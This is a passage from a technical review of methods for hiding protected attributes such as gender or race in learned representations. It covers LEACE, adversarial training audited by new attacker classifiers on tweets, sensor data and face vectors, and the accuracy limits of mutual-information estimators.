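The same example refutes a lemma in the supplement to Elazar and Goldberg's paper on Twitter messages. According to the lemma, if the labels and the attribute are balanced, a representation that reveals nothing about the attribute guarantees equalized odds. A classifier that outputs the exclusive-or satisfies parity but violates equalized odds, because it is always right when Z is 0 and always wrong when Z is 1. The error in the attempted proof is the step from two sums being equal to their individual terms being equal.

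In the exclusive-or example, the label and the attribute are unrelated. He and colleagues prove that when they are related, a useful representation cannot meet even the linear versions of both constraints. Suppose a linear score computed from R averages 1 for people who would repay and 0 for people who would default, regardless of gender. If 80% of men and 40% of women would repay, the score averages 0.8 for men and 0.4 for women. Linear guardedness requires equal averages, so it rules this score out. Equalising them would mean lowering men's scores by 0.4 relative to those of women with the same label, and the score would then reveal gender to anyone who knows the label. The only other option is a score with the same average for both labels, which carries no linear signal about repayment. The theorem therefore applies to LEACE and every other method that equalises the overall group means.

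Task-conditional LEACE, an alternative from He and colleagues, equalises the group means separately for each label and preserves the difference between groups that comes from the label. Fitting it requires examples with both the label and the attribute. Once fitted, it is a single linear map that can be applied without either.

They tested it on 19,237 chest X-rays from a hospital in New Zealand. The label was a collapsed lung, and the attribute was a chest tube, which reveals past treatment. The two are strongly associated. 88% of the images with a tube showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of those without. The table gives AUC values (0.5 is chance) for vectors from RAD-DINO, a network trained on chest X-rays. The attackers were new classifiers trained on vectors the hospital had already edited.

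| | Unedited | LEACE | Task-conditional LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tube, attacker without the diagnosis | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |
| Tube, among images with the same diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |
| The same, linear attacker only | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |
| Collapsed lung, linear classifier | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Collapsed lung, neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |

After LEACE, an attacker could still predict the tube with an AUC of 0.771 among images with the same diagnosis, where the diagnosis is no help. An auditor would have missed this leak by comparing the AUC of an attacker without the diagnosis (0.804) with the AUC from the diagnosis alone (0.886). The same audit would also have rated task-conditional LEACE as leakier (0.857), although the two methods barely differ among images with the same diagnosis.

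LEACE also made linear classifiers much worse at diagnosis. As the theorem predicts, it lowered the scores of patients with a tube, so the classifiers were more likely to miss collapsed lungs that doctors had already treated. Task-conditional LEACE avoided about three quarters of this loss in performance. Neural networks lost little performance with either method.

Some of the linear leakage after LEACE could have come from estimating the means on one set of patients and applying the edit to another, so He and colleagues also fitted both methods on the same vectors the hospital would release. A linear attacker who knew the diagnosis still scored 0.564 and 0.530 in the two diagnosis groups after LEACE, against 0.502 and 0.483 after the task-conditional version. The theorem explains this remaining leakage, which is much smaller than the leakage nonlinear attackers found.

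Another published method, which subtracts the whole mean difference between images with and without a tube, increased the leak. Part of that difference comes from the diagnosis, so the subtraction shifts images with a tube away from other images with the same diagnosis. Across three networks, it raised a neural-network attacker's AUC among images with the same diagnosis by 0.066 to 0.142 over the unedited vectors.

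The X-ray results come from one pair of variables, and only 170 images showed a tube without a collapsed lung. For a broader test, He and colleagues used CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs with labels such as "smiling". They chose 85 pairs of labels, treating one label in each pair as the task and the other as the attribute to hide, and computed the vectors with four general-purpose image networks. After LEACE, attackers who compared faces with the same task label had an average AUC between 0.860 and 0.900, depending on the network, and LEACE had removed less than a tenth of their advantage over chance.

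Task-conditional LEACE did no better against these attackers, with an AUC only 0.004 to 0.009 lower. It again improved task accuracy, mostly when the task and attribute were strongly associated. For the most strongly associated third of task-attribute pairs, it removed about two thirds of the accuracy loss that linear classifiers showed on pairs of faces that differed in the hidden attribute. Over all 85 task-attribute pairs, the improvement was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Where task and attribute were nearly unrelated, the method did very slightly worse than LEACE, perhaps because it removes two directions from the vector instead of one.

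### The dispute over the right constraint

In 2016, the news organisation ProPublica examined COMPAS, a score that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. As Matsui Smola and Smola recount, ProPublica found that among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants had received a high-risk label nearly twice as often as white defendants, which violates equalized odds. The developer, Northpointe, replied that the score was calibrated, meaning that defendants with the same score reoffended at the same rate in both groups. Both findings could be true, because only a perfect predictor can satisfy both criteria when the groups reoffend at different rates.

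Parity and equalized odds conflict in the same way. In 2016, Moritz Hardt and colleagues made two objections to parity, which Gupta and colleagues discuss. Parity rules out accurate predictions if the attribute is related to the label. It also permits a bank to select carefully in one group and at random in the other. In the loan example, the bank could approve exactly the 80% of men who would repay and hold a lottery that approves 80% of women. This satisfies parity, but the bank would be wrong about 56% of women and no men.

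Gupta and colleagues reply that a limit on I(R;Z) prevents such a scheme, because nobody who receives R can tell which group a person belongs to. This is true of later users, but an encoder that can infer gender from the application could run the lottery itself and output only the result, which would be independent of gender. A constraint on R therefore protects against abuse by users of the representation, but only equalized odds rules out the lottery.

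Parity doesn't require labels, so a data owner can enforce it before anyone has decided what to predict. It also doesn't assume that the labels are fair. If women repay less often because the bank has charged them higher interest, equalized odds lets the bank keep refusing them. Gupta and colleagues cite research in which parity best matched people's sense of fairness, but add that making up for past discrimination may require deliberately violating parity.

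The main argument for equalized odds is that it allows a perfect predictor and compares only people who are alike in the respect that matters for the decision. *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (2019) also considers accuracy parity, which allows a perfect predictor too but requires only that the overall error rate be the same in each group. Matsui Smola and Smola think the choice depends on the setting. They suggest that equal error rates may be the priority for courts, while employers may need to put equal selection rates first.

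He and colleagues favour the conditional constraint for privacy, arguing that recipients may know the diagnosis anyway and the hospital should hide only information that goes beyond it. This argument is convincing if the patients have agreed to reveal the diagnosis. But if a stranger obtains the vectors, the patient may care about everything the stranger can infer, including what follows from the diagnosis. If so, the attack without the diagnosis is the relevant one, and LEACE did better against it.

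### Causes and wrong labels

Independence describes how often values occur together, not why a model reached a decision. In the toy example by Zhang and colleagues, the adversarially trained model satisfied parity by giving the attribute a negative weight. Changing only the attribute on an applicant's form would change the score, so the attribute has a direct causal effect on a score that is statistically independent of it. Conversely, a model that never uses gender can still produce scores that depend on it through occupation. Mutual information has the same value whether that dependence reflects discrimination by employers, free choice or both. Matsui Smola and Smola explicitly leave causal notions of fairness and fairness between individuals outside their framework.

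Label errors are a problem for both criteria. Roh and colleagues change two labels in their loan example, so that two men who would repay count as defaulters. After training on the altered data, the classifier constrained to parity still approves men and women at the same rate, but its accuracy on the true labels falls from 80% to 60%.

The altered data could also mislead an audit for equalized odds. According to the recorded labels, two of the five men and two of the five women would repay. A bank that followed these labels exactly would satisfy both parity and equalized odds, and a discriminator would find no information about gender in its decisions, whether or not it was also given the recorded labels. Yet the bank would refuse half of the men who would actually repay and none of the women who would.

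## Experiments that train a new attacker on the finished representation

When a discriminator's accuracy falls to chance, either the representation no longer leaks the protected attribute or the discriminator is failing to detect a leak that remains. The direct test is to freeze the encoder and train a new classifier, which Elazar and Goldberg call the attacker, to predict the attribute from the representation.

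The researcher freezes the encoder and computes R for a set of cases whose attribute Z is known. A new classifier, the attacker, then learns to predict Z from these vectors, without access to the encoder or the original inputs. The researcher tests the attacker on held-out cases and compares the result with the discriminator's. Even if the attacker and discriminator have the same architecture and training data, the attacker's task is easier because the encoder no longer changes in response to what the attacker learns.

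Öztürk and colleagues point out that the one-sided rule also applies to the attacker, because it is still a classifier. Doing better than chance on new cases proves leakage in the population those cases come from, but performing at chance doesn't rule leakage out, because the attacker may just be a bad one.

An attacker does better than chance only if its accuracy is higher than luck would explain. On 10,000 independent test cases with two equally common attribute values, the accuracy of guessing has a standard error of half a percentage point, so an accuracy of 56% could not be luck. But test cases are often not independent. For example, 10,000 tweets by a few hundred people contain much less evidence about gender than 10,000 tweets by 10,000 people.

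### Tweets that still revealed their authors

Elazar and Goldberg chose two tasks that should have little to do with demographics. They removed emojis and the names of other users from tweets. In the sentiment task, a model predicts whether the missing emojis were positive or negative. In the mention task, it predicts whether the tweet named another user. The attributes to hide were race, gender and age, each with two values. The race labels came from an earlier project that had inferred them from the author's location and wording, so Elazar and Goldberg regard race as an extreme case, in which language strongly predicts the attribute. The gender and age labels covered 436 users whose profiles annotators had checked.

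The encoder was a recurrent neural network that reads a tweet word by word. The discriminator and the attacker each had one hidden layer of 300 units. Each dataset had roughly 160,000 training tweets and 10,000 development tweets, balanced so that chance accuracy was 50% for both the task and the attribute. The attacker trained on the same tweets as the discriminator. Elazar and Goldberg describe this as the worst case for an attacker, since the encoder had learned to hide the attribute in those tweets.

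During training, the discriminator's accuracy on the development tweets dropped to around 50% and stayed there. In the sentiment task, its accuracy at predicting race was 49.0% after 50 passes through the data. The new attacker reached 56.0% on the same tweets.

| Task and attribute | Attacker, no adversarial training | Discriminator, distance from 50% | Attacker after adversarial training | Minimum leakage |
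|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, race | 64.5% | 1.0 points | 56.0% | 0.010 bits |
| Mention, race | 71.5% | 3.9 points | 63.1% | 0.050 bits |
| Mention, gender | 60.1% | 0.5 points | 58.5% | 0.021 bits |
| Mention, age | 59.4% | 0.4 points | 57.3% | 0.015 bits |

The last column applies Fano's inequality to the attacker's accuracy. Adversarial training reduced leakage at least for race in the sentiment task, where the attacker's advantage over chance fell from 14.5 to 6.0 points. For gender it fell only from 10.1 to 8.5, although the discriminator's accuracy was within half a point of chance.

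The attacker had the same architecture as the discriminator, so a lack of capacity cannot explain the difference. The discriminator was large enough to use the information, but it failed to learn how while the encoder kept changing.

The encoder might also have removed the attribute only from its representations of the tweets it was trained on. Elazar and Goldberg tested this by training attackers on 90% of the encoder's training tweets and testing them on the remaining 10%. If the explanation were right, these attackers should have scored at chance, but they scored between 58.1% and 64.3%.

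An accuracy of 56% also hides differences between tweets. Elazar and Goldberg repeated the race and sentiment experiment with ten random starting points and trained an attacker on each. At least nine of the ten attackers agreed on 946 development tweets, compared with about 215 expected from coin tosses. The majority was right about 776 of the 946, or 82%. Words in the tweets that attackers consistently got right were rarer in the training data than words in tweets on which they were evenly split. This fits the researchers' guess that some revealing words appeared too rarely in training for the encoder to learn to hide them.

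### Attempts to strengthen the discriminator

Elazar and Goldberg then tried to close the gap from the discriminator's side. They gave it up to 8,000 hidden units, varied the weight λ, and trained the encoder against two, three or five discriminators at once. The attacker stayed the same. Its accuracy after the best setting of each kind was:

| | Sentiment, race | Mention, gender | Mention, age |
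|---|---|---|---|
| Standard discriminator | 56.0% | 58.5% | 57.3% |
| Larger discriminator | 56.2% | 55.4% | 54.3% |
| Different λ | 56.8% | 54.9% | 53.2% |
| Several discriminators | 54.8% | 54.1% | 55.7% |

These are the lowest of several noisy results, so they probably make the methods look slightly better than they are. Even so, none reaches 50%, and no setting was best for all three attributes. With five discriminators, accuracy on the sentiment task stayed at chance for the first five passes through the data, and with ten, the encoder never learned the task. Restarting the discriminator at intervals, giving it a head start, or adding hidden layers did not help either.

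Some changes increased leakage even though the discriminator stayed near chance. With λ = 3, the discriminator for race was within 0.1 points of chance in the sentiment task, but the attacker reached 60.2%, compared with 56.0% at the default λ of 1. With 5,000 hidden units, the discriminator for age was within 0.6 points of chance, but the attacker reached 60.2%, more than the 59.4% it achieved on an encoder without any adversarial training.

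In another test, the training data linked race to sentiment, as real data often link an attribute to a label. The attacker trained and tested on balanced data, so that it could not score well just by inferring the sentiment. It scored 73.5% without adversarial training and 60.6% with the standard discriminator. Of the stronger versions, only the group of five lowered the score further, to 58.6%.

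### Whether the leak extends to new authors

In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes Revisited*, Barrett, Kementchedjhieva, Elazar and two colleagues (2019) challenged part of this evidence. They returned to the mention task with gender and age, and asked whether the attacker had learned general patterns or quirks of one collection of tweets. The 436 users had written up to a thousand tweets each. If one person's tweets appear in both the training and the test data, an attacker can memorise which gender goes with that person's favourite subjects.

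Barrett and colleagues set aside 10,000 tweets by authors who did not appear in the training data. After adversarial training, the attacker predicted gender for these tweets with 53.7% accuracy and age with 53.5%. Both results were significantly above chance, but well below the original 58.5% and 57.3%. The new authors explain only part of the drop, because the replication had already shown 3.9 points less leakage for gender and 2.6 points less for age on the original development tweets. Barrett and colleagues thought this earlier difference might be due to their smaller training set.

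They also applied the same attackers to other collections: two new sets of tweets, blogs, hotel reviews and other social media posts. Most accuracies were close to 50%. The main exceptions were age on blogs, at 55.1%, and gender on tweets by 100 new authors, at 52.6%, which they did not count as significant. Attackers on the encoder without adversarial training did no better on the new collections. For age, their accuracy fell from 67.9% on the held-out authors to between 50.3% and 51.0% elsewhere.

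Barrett and colleagues conclude that the leaks seem restricted to the original data and would not bias the model's decisions on new samples. Their result on held-out authors does not quite fit that conclusion, since 53.5% is still a small leak (at least 0.003 bits). They tested the attackers on the other collections without retraining them. The attackers' failure there shows that the patterns learned from the original data do not carry over, but someone with labelled blog posts could train a new attacker on those posts.

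Elazar and Goldberg had run their own test on new data, for race in the sentiment task. On 166,000 tweets not used in the adversarial training, the attacker scored 59.7%, up from 56.0%. These tweets came from the same corpus, which has 2.8 million users and race labels based partly on words. Barrett and colleagues did not examine race.

The leak of race is well established for tweets of that kind and is at least 0.027 bits. The leaks of gender and age are real for new authors in the same collection, but much smaller than the first paper suggested. Nobody in this exchange tested an attacker trained on a different collection. These results do not make a discriminator's failure reliable evidence that an attribute has been removed. Barrett and colleagues describe their results as "orthogonal" to the original finding that adversarial training does not always remove an attribute.

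### Six methods on motion-sensor data

Chen and colleagues found much larger leaks when they attacked six adversarial methods, using recordings from motion sensors that 24 people had carried during everyday activities such as walking. The methods were supposed to alter the recordings to hide the person's gender and identity while keeping the activity recognisable. In what Chen and colleagues call a probing attack, the attacker runs recordings with known attributes through the finished system and trains a new classifier on the altered versions. The attacker doesn't need to know how the system works inside.

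They report a normalised accuracy gain, which is the share of the possible improvement over guessing that a classifier achieves:

gain = (accuracy − guessing) / (accuracy on original data − guessing).

"Guessing" means always choosing the most common value, and an attacker that does worse than guessing is counted as having zero gain. For gender, guessing is right 57.0% of the time, and a classifier trained on the original recordings is right 98.0% of the time. After a method called GAP altered the recordings, the attacker was right 83.3% of the time, so its gain over guessing was about 64% of the classifier's.

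| Method | Gender: own discriminator | Gender: new attacker | Identity: own discriminator | Identity: new attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADV | 14.2% | 62.9% | 7.3% | 37.3% |
| GAP | 0.0% | 64.2% | 0.0% | 49.5% |
| MSDA | 0.0% | 65.4% | 5.9% | 46.6% |
| BDQ | 18.2% | 56.0% | 5.8% | 30.8% |
| PPDAR | 0.2% | 65.7% | 0.9% | 49.8% |
| MaSS | 1.3% | 65.1% | 1.2% | 49.8% |

Ranking the methods by their own discriminators is also misleading. GAP looks perfect by this measure and BDQ looks worst, but the new attacker found the least leakage after BDQ, with large variation between runs. BDQ trains its encoder to make the discriminator uncertain instead of wrong, but this did not remove the leak here.

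The attackers predicted gender correctly for 80% to 84% of the recordings. By Fano's inequality, the altered recordings therefore carried at least 0.26 to 0.35 bits of information about gender, out of a possible 0.99. These lower bounds are several times those for the tweets.

However, the same 24 people appear in the training and test data, because a classifier can only name people it was trained on. An attacker can therefore infer gender by recognising the person. After GAP, the attacker named the right person 48% of the time. If half of its wrong answers had the right gender, it would get the gender right 74% of the time this way alone. The experiment shows that the six discriminators missed a great deal of information, but it doesn't show how well an attacker could predict the gender of someone outside the training data.

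### Replacing the data instead of training against a discriminator

Chen and colleagues' own method, PASS (private attributes protection with stochastic data substitution), does not use a discriminator. It draws each replacement from a fixed list, usually of 4,096 training examples. Dhar and colleagues' face-recognition method is also called PASS but is unrelated.

A neural network converts the original recording x into a vector f(x), and every example x′ on the list has a learned vector g(x′). The probability of choosing x′ is proportional to

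exp(cos(f(x), g(x′)) / 0.01),

where the cosine measures how closely the two vectors point in the same direction. The division by 0.01 makes the choice sensitive: an example whose cosine is 0.01 higher is 2.7 times as likely.

Training adjusts these probabilities with three goals. For each value of a private attribute, the replacements should spread widely over the list. A replacement should have the same useful attribute as the original, so that a walking recording is replaced by another walking recording. Each original should have only a few likely replacements, which preserves other, unlabelled features. Together, these goals favour replacements that are each used for a small group of similar recordings by both men and women.

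On the motion-sensor data, the new attacker's gain was 0.0% for both gender and identity. Its gain for activity was 98.1%, higher than with any of the six adversarial methods. When the attacker had twice as much training data as the defender, its gains for the two private attributes remained at zero and its gain for activity was 95.7%.

The method can discard useful information, a drawback that did not appear in the motion data. With photographs of celebrities, Chen and colleagues hid gender and preserved smiling and apparent youth. The attacker's gain for gender was 4.9%, compared with 83.0% to 99.9% for the adversarial methods. But the gain for "attractive", a label not used in training, was only 58.1%, compared with 77.6% to 94.6% for the adversarial methods. The protection also weakens when private and useful attributes overlap. When the researchers tried to hide smiling but preserve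 open mouths and high cheekbones, the attacker still recognised smiles with 81.2% accuracy.

A gain of zero does not mean zero information either, because the metric depends on plain accuracy. In one set of voice recordings, 80% were by men, and after substitution the attacker identified gender with 79.9% accuracy, a gain of zero. As in the example of applicants with a disability, the recordings could still carry up to 0.32 of the 0.72 bits of uncertainty about gender even if the best possible attacker did no better than always guessing "male". Nothing suggests that this happened, but log loss or balanced accuracy would have been a better test. The upper bound that Chen and colleagues derive for their method could also help if they reported its value for the finished system.

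### Face-recognition vectors

Öztürk and colleagues used attacks to compare TEMPER with ten earlier methods for hiding gender or ethnicity. They trained all the methods and attackers on one large collection of photographs, then tested how well the attackers predicted the attribute for people in other collections. Without protection, the strongest attacker predicted gender with a balanced accuracy of 96.0%, where chance is 50%.

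One experiment attacked the variant of TEMPER that applies the privacy loss to a noisy vector but stores the vector without the noise. At four privacy weights from 10 to 10,000, the classifier used in training predicted gender with at most 51.8% accuracy, while a new neural network predicted it from the stored vectors with at least 62.2%. In a related model with a weight of 1,000, the vectors were useless for recognising people, but an attacker could still predict gender from them with 63.4% accuracy.

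The privacy loss can increase leakage when it acts on the stored vector itself. In a simplified version of TEMPER that started from random weights, leakage was 66.3% without the privacy loss and 71.8% with a strong one. Leakage was 51.2% when the same version started from the principal components, the directions in which the face vectors vary most.

The ensemble method by Dhar and colleagues, which trains against several discriminators, also barely hid gender from a new attacker. Its lowest gender leakage at any setting was 91.0%.

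LEACE, the formula that equalises group means, behaved as its theorem predicts. A linear attacker's accuracy at predicting gender fell from 65.1% to 48.0%, while a neural network's barely changed, from 95.8% to 96.0%. An auditor who used only the linear attacker would have concluded that LEACE had removed all the information about gender, even though the neural network could still predict it almost perfectly.

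### What makes an attack informative

Detecting such a failure takes more than one kind of attacker. Öztürk and colleagues used four and reported the best result: a linear classifier, a neural network with four hidden layers, a support vector classifier (which draws smooth curved boundaries) and a nearest-neighbour classifier (which copies the attribute of the most similar vectors in its training data). The neural network was often the strongest, but in one version of TEMPER with a nonlinear encoder, it scored 50.0% and the linear classifier 50.8%, while the nearest-neighbour attacker reached 64.3%.

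Taking the highest score among several attackers can slightly overstate leakage, because that score will tend to lie slightly above 50% even if none of them can predict the attribute. Öztürk and colleagues therefore count gender leakage of up to 52.5% as "near chance".

Testing some defences requires an attacker designed for them. PE-MIU, one of the earlier methods, cuts each face vector into blocks and shuffles them. With blocks of 32 numbers, the general-purpose attackers reached 69.6% for gender. An attacker that first worked out the original order of the blocks reached 91.1%.

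The attacker should be tested on people who were not in its training data. Otherwise it can match a new vector to a labelled one of the same person and copy the label. Osorio-Roig and colleagues recovered gender from protected face vectors this way, according to Öztürk and colleagues. Testing on new people measures the part of the leak that a protection method might be able to remove.

Attacking new people is harder, but the attacker should still be trained on the type of data it will face. Öztürk and colleagues did this by training attackers on half of the people in each test collection and attacking the other half. For gender, one version of TEMPER remained near chance and another rose slightly above the near-chance threshold, to 53.6%. For ethnicity, where chance is 25% because there are four groups, every version they tested rose above the threshold of 27.5%, and one went from 36.2% to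 53.4%. These results suggest that an attacker's failure on a new collection can reflect its training data more than the representation. The exchange about tweets lacked this test.

Whether a network learns anything from the information in a representation can also depend on how its inputs are scaled. In the variant with noise, a privacy weight of 1,000 pushed all the stored vectors close to one common direction, so they differed only slightly. Öztürk and colleagues trained a deep network on these vectors without rescaling them, using a loss that did not compensate for unequal group sizes. The network assigned every photograph to the larger group, which gives a balanced accuracy of 50%. The attackers that found the leak used inputs with each coordinate rescaled to a standard mean and spread, and a loss that gave both genders equal weight.

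Ruining the representation also lowers the attacker's score, so Öztürk and colleagues report recognition accuracy alongside leakage. They measure accuracy as the share of same-person comparisons that the system accepts when its threshold lets through one in a thousand comparisons between different people. This share is 97.6% for the unprotected vectors. PFRNet, an autoencoder method, reduced gender leakage to chance level, but its recognition accuracy was below 0.1%.

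Two controls test whether the attribute labels contributed anything. Both shorten the vectors without using labels, one by keeping the leading principal components and the other by keeping randomly chosen coordinates. Reducing the 512 numbers to 22 principal components lowered gender leakage from 96.0% to 58.4%, with a recognition accuracy of 82.3%. TEMPER with 22 numbers reached 52.2% leakage and 82.4% recognition accuracy. Keeping only the principal components thus achieved 86% of TEMPER's reduction in leakage at that length. Across most of the range of leakage, the controls almost always performed better than four of the ten earlier methods, including the ensemble method by Dhar and colleagues.

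The labels made a large difference when leakage was near chance. With gender leakage of at most 52.5%, the controls kept at most 5.1% recognition accuracy, compared with 76.7% for FaRM, the best earlier method, and 82.4% for TEMPER. With ethnicity leakage near chance, TEMPER kept 79.6% and the better control kept 37.3%, but that comparison holds only for attackers who had not trained on the test collection.

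## Tests of mutual-information estimators where the true value is known

When an attacker predicts an attribute better than chance, nobody can check how much of the leak it missed. *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* (2019) notes that researchers typically have samples but not the underlying distributions, and that estimates made from samples are brittle. To measure an estimator's error, researchers run it on artificial data whose mutual information they can calculate from how they generated the data.

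### Counting cases

If the prediction and the attribute each have only a few values, a table of counts is enough. Suppose the bank sorts 1,000 decisions by gender and finds 400 approved men, 100 refused men, 200 approved women and 300 refused women. Dividing each count by 1,000 and putting the shares into the formula for mutual information gives 0.086 nats.

This estimate is slightly too high on average. Even if decisions are independent of gender, chance makes the approval rates in a sample differ a little, and since the estimate can't be negative, the errors don't cancel. For a table with r rows, c columns and N cases, the average excess is about (r − 1)(c − 1)/(2N) nats, or 0.0005 nats for a two-by-two table with 1,000 cases. With no leak, the estimate from such a table would exceed 0.0019 nats only about one time in twenty.

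A guarantee that holds for every distribution is much weaker. *Confidence Intervals for the Mutual Information* (2013) derives one from the numbers of cells and cases. For the bank's table, the standard error is only about 0.012 nats, but the paper's simplest 95% interval extends 0.68 nats to either side of the estimate, almost the whole range from 0 to 0.693. With 100,000 cases, it still extends 0.105 nats to either side. The paper also derives a tighter interval that uses the observed counts.

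Counting becomes unreliable when the representation R is a long vector of real numbers. Cutting each of five coordinates in half gives 32 cells, and with two genders and 1,000 applicants the bias is 0.016 nats. Twenty coordinates give more than a million cells, so nearly every applicant would be alone in a cell, and R would appear to determine gender completely. Abdelaleem, Martini and Nemenman (2025) note in *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data* that the number of samples traditional methods need grows exponentially with the dimension. Neural estimators are meant to avoid this growth.

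### Making data with a known answer

The standard test data are correlated Gaussians. X and Y each have d coordinates with a standard normal distribution, and each coordinate of X has correlation ρ with its partner in Y. The mutual information is then

I(X;Y) = −(d/2) ln(1 − ρ²),

which is 2.88 nats for 20 coordinates and a correlation of 0.5.

Gaussian data are easy for estimators because correlations capture all the dependence between X and Y. A reversible transformation of X or Y leaves the mutual information unchanged, so a researcher can make the test harder by cubing every coordinate of Y or winding the data into a spiral, and still know the true value. In *Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation*, Foresti, Franzese and colleagues (2026) trained neural networks to perform more elaborate reversible transformations. Every estimator they tried did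 markedly worse on the transformed data than on the plain Gaussians.

The true mutual information can also be known for pairs of real images. The researcher picks one of the ten digits at random, then independently picks two handwritten examples of it. If every image shows its digit unmistakably, the two images share only the digit's identity, so their mutual information is ln 10, or 2.30 nats. The assumption is less safe for photographs. Abdelaleem and colleagues paired noisy photographs from 100 categories, which would share 6.6 bits if the categories were perfectly distinct. Their estimates levelled off at about 4 bits. They attributed the difference to similar categories, but there is no exact value to confirm this.

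### Matched and shuffled pairs

Three widely used neural estimators train a network, called a critic, to distinguish matched pairs (R and Z from the same case) from shuffled pairs (R and Z from different cases). The critic gives each pair a score T(r,z). If R and Z are independent, matched and shuffled pairs have the same distribution, so no critic can separate them.

*MINE* (2018), short for mutual information neural estimation, trains the critic to maximise the right-hand side of

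I(R;Z) ≥ E_matched[T] − log E_shuffled[e^T].

The best critic's score is the logarithm of the density ratio P(r,z)/(P(r)P(z)), which measures how much more common a pair is than it would be if r and z were independent. For the bank's decisions, the scores are 0.288 for an approved man, −0.405 for an approved woman, −0.693 for a refused man and 0.405 for a refused woman. They average 0.086 over matched pairs. The formula's second term is the logarithm of the average of e^T over shuffled pairs. That average is 1, so the term is zero and the formula returns the true value of 0.086 nats. Because of this term, a critic can't raise the result by giving every pair a high score.

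In practice, sample averages replace both expectations. The logarithm of a sample average is too low on average. The formula subtracts this logarithm, so the estimate for a given critic is too high on average, and MINE's output is not a strict lower bound.

NWJ, named after XuanLong Nguyen, Martin Wainwright and Michael Jordan, removes the logarithm:

I(R;Z) ≥ E_matched[T] − E_shuffled[e^(T−1)].

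Sample averages now give an unbiased estimate of the bound for any fixed critic, but the bound is looser. The MINE paper shows that the same critic never gets a higher value from this formula than from MINE's.

Both formulas can be very noisy, because they average an exponential over shuffled pairs. Song and Ermon (2019), in *Understanding the Limitations of Variational Mutual Information Estimators*, prove that even with a perfect critic, the variance of the NWJ estimate from n shuffled pairs is at least

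(e^I − 1)/n,

and that MINE's variance obeys the same limit as n grows. With 1,000 pairs and a true value of 10 nats, the standard deviation is at least 4.7 nats. When X and Y are strongly dependent, the average comes mostly from rare shuffled pairs that happen to fit together, and a sample usually contains too few of them. Song and Ermon's own estimator, SMILE, caps the critic's scores in the second term. On Gaussian data this reduced the variance by nearly two orders of magnitude compared with NWJ, at similar bias.

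InfoNCE turns the problem into a multiple-choice test. For each representation in a batch of n cases, the critic has to pick out the matching attribute from the n attributes in the batch. With f = e^T, the estimate is the batch average of

log [ f(rᵢ,zᵢ) / ((1/n) Σⱼ f(rᵢ,zⱼ)) ].

The correct answer is one of the n options, so the denominator is at least f(rᵢ,zᵢ)/n and the InfoNCE estimate cannot exceed log n. With 64 samples, the ceiling is 4.16 nats. InfoNCE is much less noisy than the other two estimators but biased downwards, and raising the ceiling takes a lot of computation because the critic has to score n² pairs.

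An ordinary discriminator q is a special case of a critic. Setting T = log q(z | r) − log P(z) makes the average of e^T over shuffled pairs exactly 1, because the discriminator's probabilities sum to one. MINE's formula then reduces to H(Z) − loss(q), the estimate used throughout adversarial training. So for an attribute with a few values, the discriminator avoids the noisy exponential average. MINE and NWJ are more useful when Z is a long vector whose probabilities are hard to write down.

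### The log N limit

McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, prove that no cleverer formula can certify a large amount of mutual information from a small sample. Suppose a method computes a number B from N samples, and suppose that B is at most the true mutual information with probability at least 99%, whatever the distribution. Then for every distribution and every N ≥ 50, with probability at least 96%,

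B ≤ 2 ln N + 5.

For 1,000 samples, this is 18.8 nats. The limit applies to any method with such a guarantee, neural or not.

Their related result for the Kullback-Leibler divergence has a shorter proof and a limit of ln N. The proof starts with two distributions P and Q that are very far apart, and a method that estimates a lower bound on D(P‖Q) from N draws from Q. Replacing each draw from Q, with probability 1/N, by a draw from P gives a new distribution. This distribution assigns every outcome at least 1/N of its probability under P, so its divergence from P is at most ln N. A set of N draws from it has at least a one-in-four chance of containing no replacement, in which case the sample looks exactly like one from Q. A method whose bound is almost never too high for the new distribution therefore can't give a bound above ln N for Q either.

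*Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* (2019) concludes that the sample size must grow exponentially with the mutual information one wants to certify. The MINE paper had claimed much slower growth. McAllester and Stratos traced this claim to an error in the paper's proof, which applied a standard inequality to the critic's score instead of to the exponential of the score.

Estimates without a guarantee can exceed the limit. McAllester and Stratos propose estimating two entropies, each from the log loss of a probability model, and subtracting one from the other. They tested this "difference of entropies" on Gaussians with 128 coordinates, in batches of 128 pairs, for which InfoNCE's ceiling is 4.85 nats:

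| True value (nats) | MINE | NWJ | InfoNCE | Difference of entropies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.13 | 2.57 | 1.99 | 2.73 | 4.19 |
| 18.41 | 9.38 | 9.25 | 4.82 | 18.38 |
| 106.29 | 34.56 | 50.46 | 4.85 | 104.18 |

The new estimator had an advantage here because its models were Gaussian, like the data, although logistic models did about as well. McAllester and Stratos also chose each estimator's settings to bring its final estimate as close as possible to the true value, which is impossible on real data.

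### Consistency tests

Song and Ermon suggest three checks that don't require knowing the true mutual information. The estimate should be zero for independent variables, processing the data should not increase it, and it should be twice as large for two independent copies of a pair as for one.

None of the estimators passed all of these checks on images, where X was the whole image and Y was its top rows. InfoNCE, MINE and SMILE correctly gave zero when Y contained no rows. But for two independent images, their estimates doubled only when Y had very few rows, and hardly rose when it had many. An estimator built on generative models doubled almost perfectly but failed the independence check and, on colour photographs, the processing check.

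Satisfying all three conditions would not prove that an estimator is accurate either, because one that always returned half the true value would satisfy them too. Song and Ermon accept this because they care mainly about raising or lowering mutual information, and a constant factor does not interfere with that. But a bank that used such an estimator to report how much its representation leaks would report half the true amount.

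### What matters for an attribute with two values

The log N limit rarely matters when Z is gender or another two-valued attribute, because the mutual information cannot exceed 0.693 nats. Even if R revealed gender completely, InfoNCE with batches of 64 would give an estimate of about 0.685 nats, far below its ceiling of 4.16. Song and Ermon's lower limit on the standard deviation is also only 0.03 at 0.693 nats with 1,000 shuffled pairs. The ceiling does matter for attributes with many values. Identifying one person among 10,000, all equally likely, requires 9.2 nats, and an InfoNCE estimate from a batch of 64 could reach less than half of that.

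Errors that look negligible in these tests can be larger than the leak of a two-valued attribute. McAllester and Stratos applied their estimator to pairs of related news articles and obtained 120 bits. For shuffled articles, where the true value is zero, they obtained −2.38 bits and described this as close to zero. That error is small compared with 120 bits, but it is more than twice the maximum leak of a two-valued attribute, which is 1 bit.

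### No universal winner

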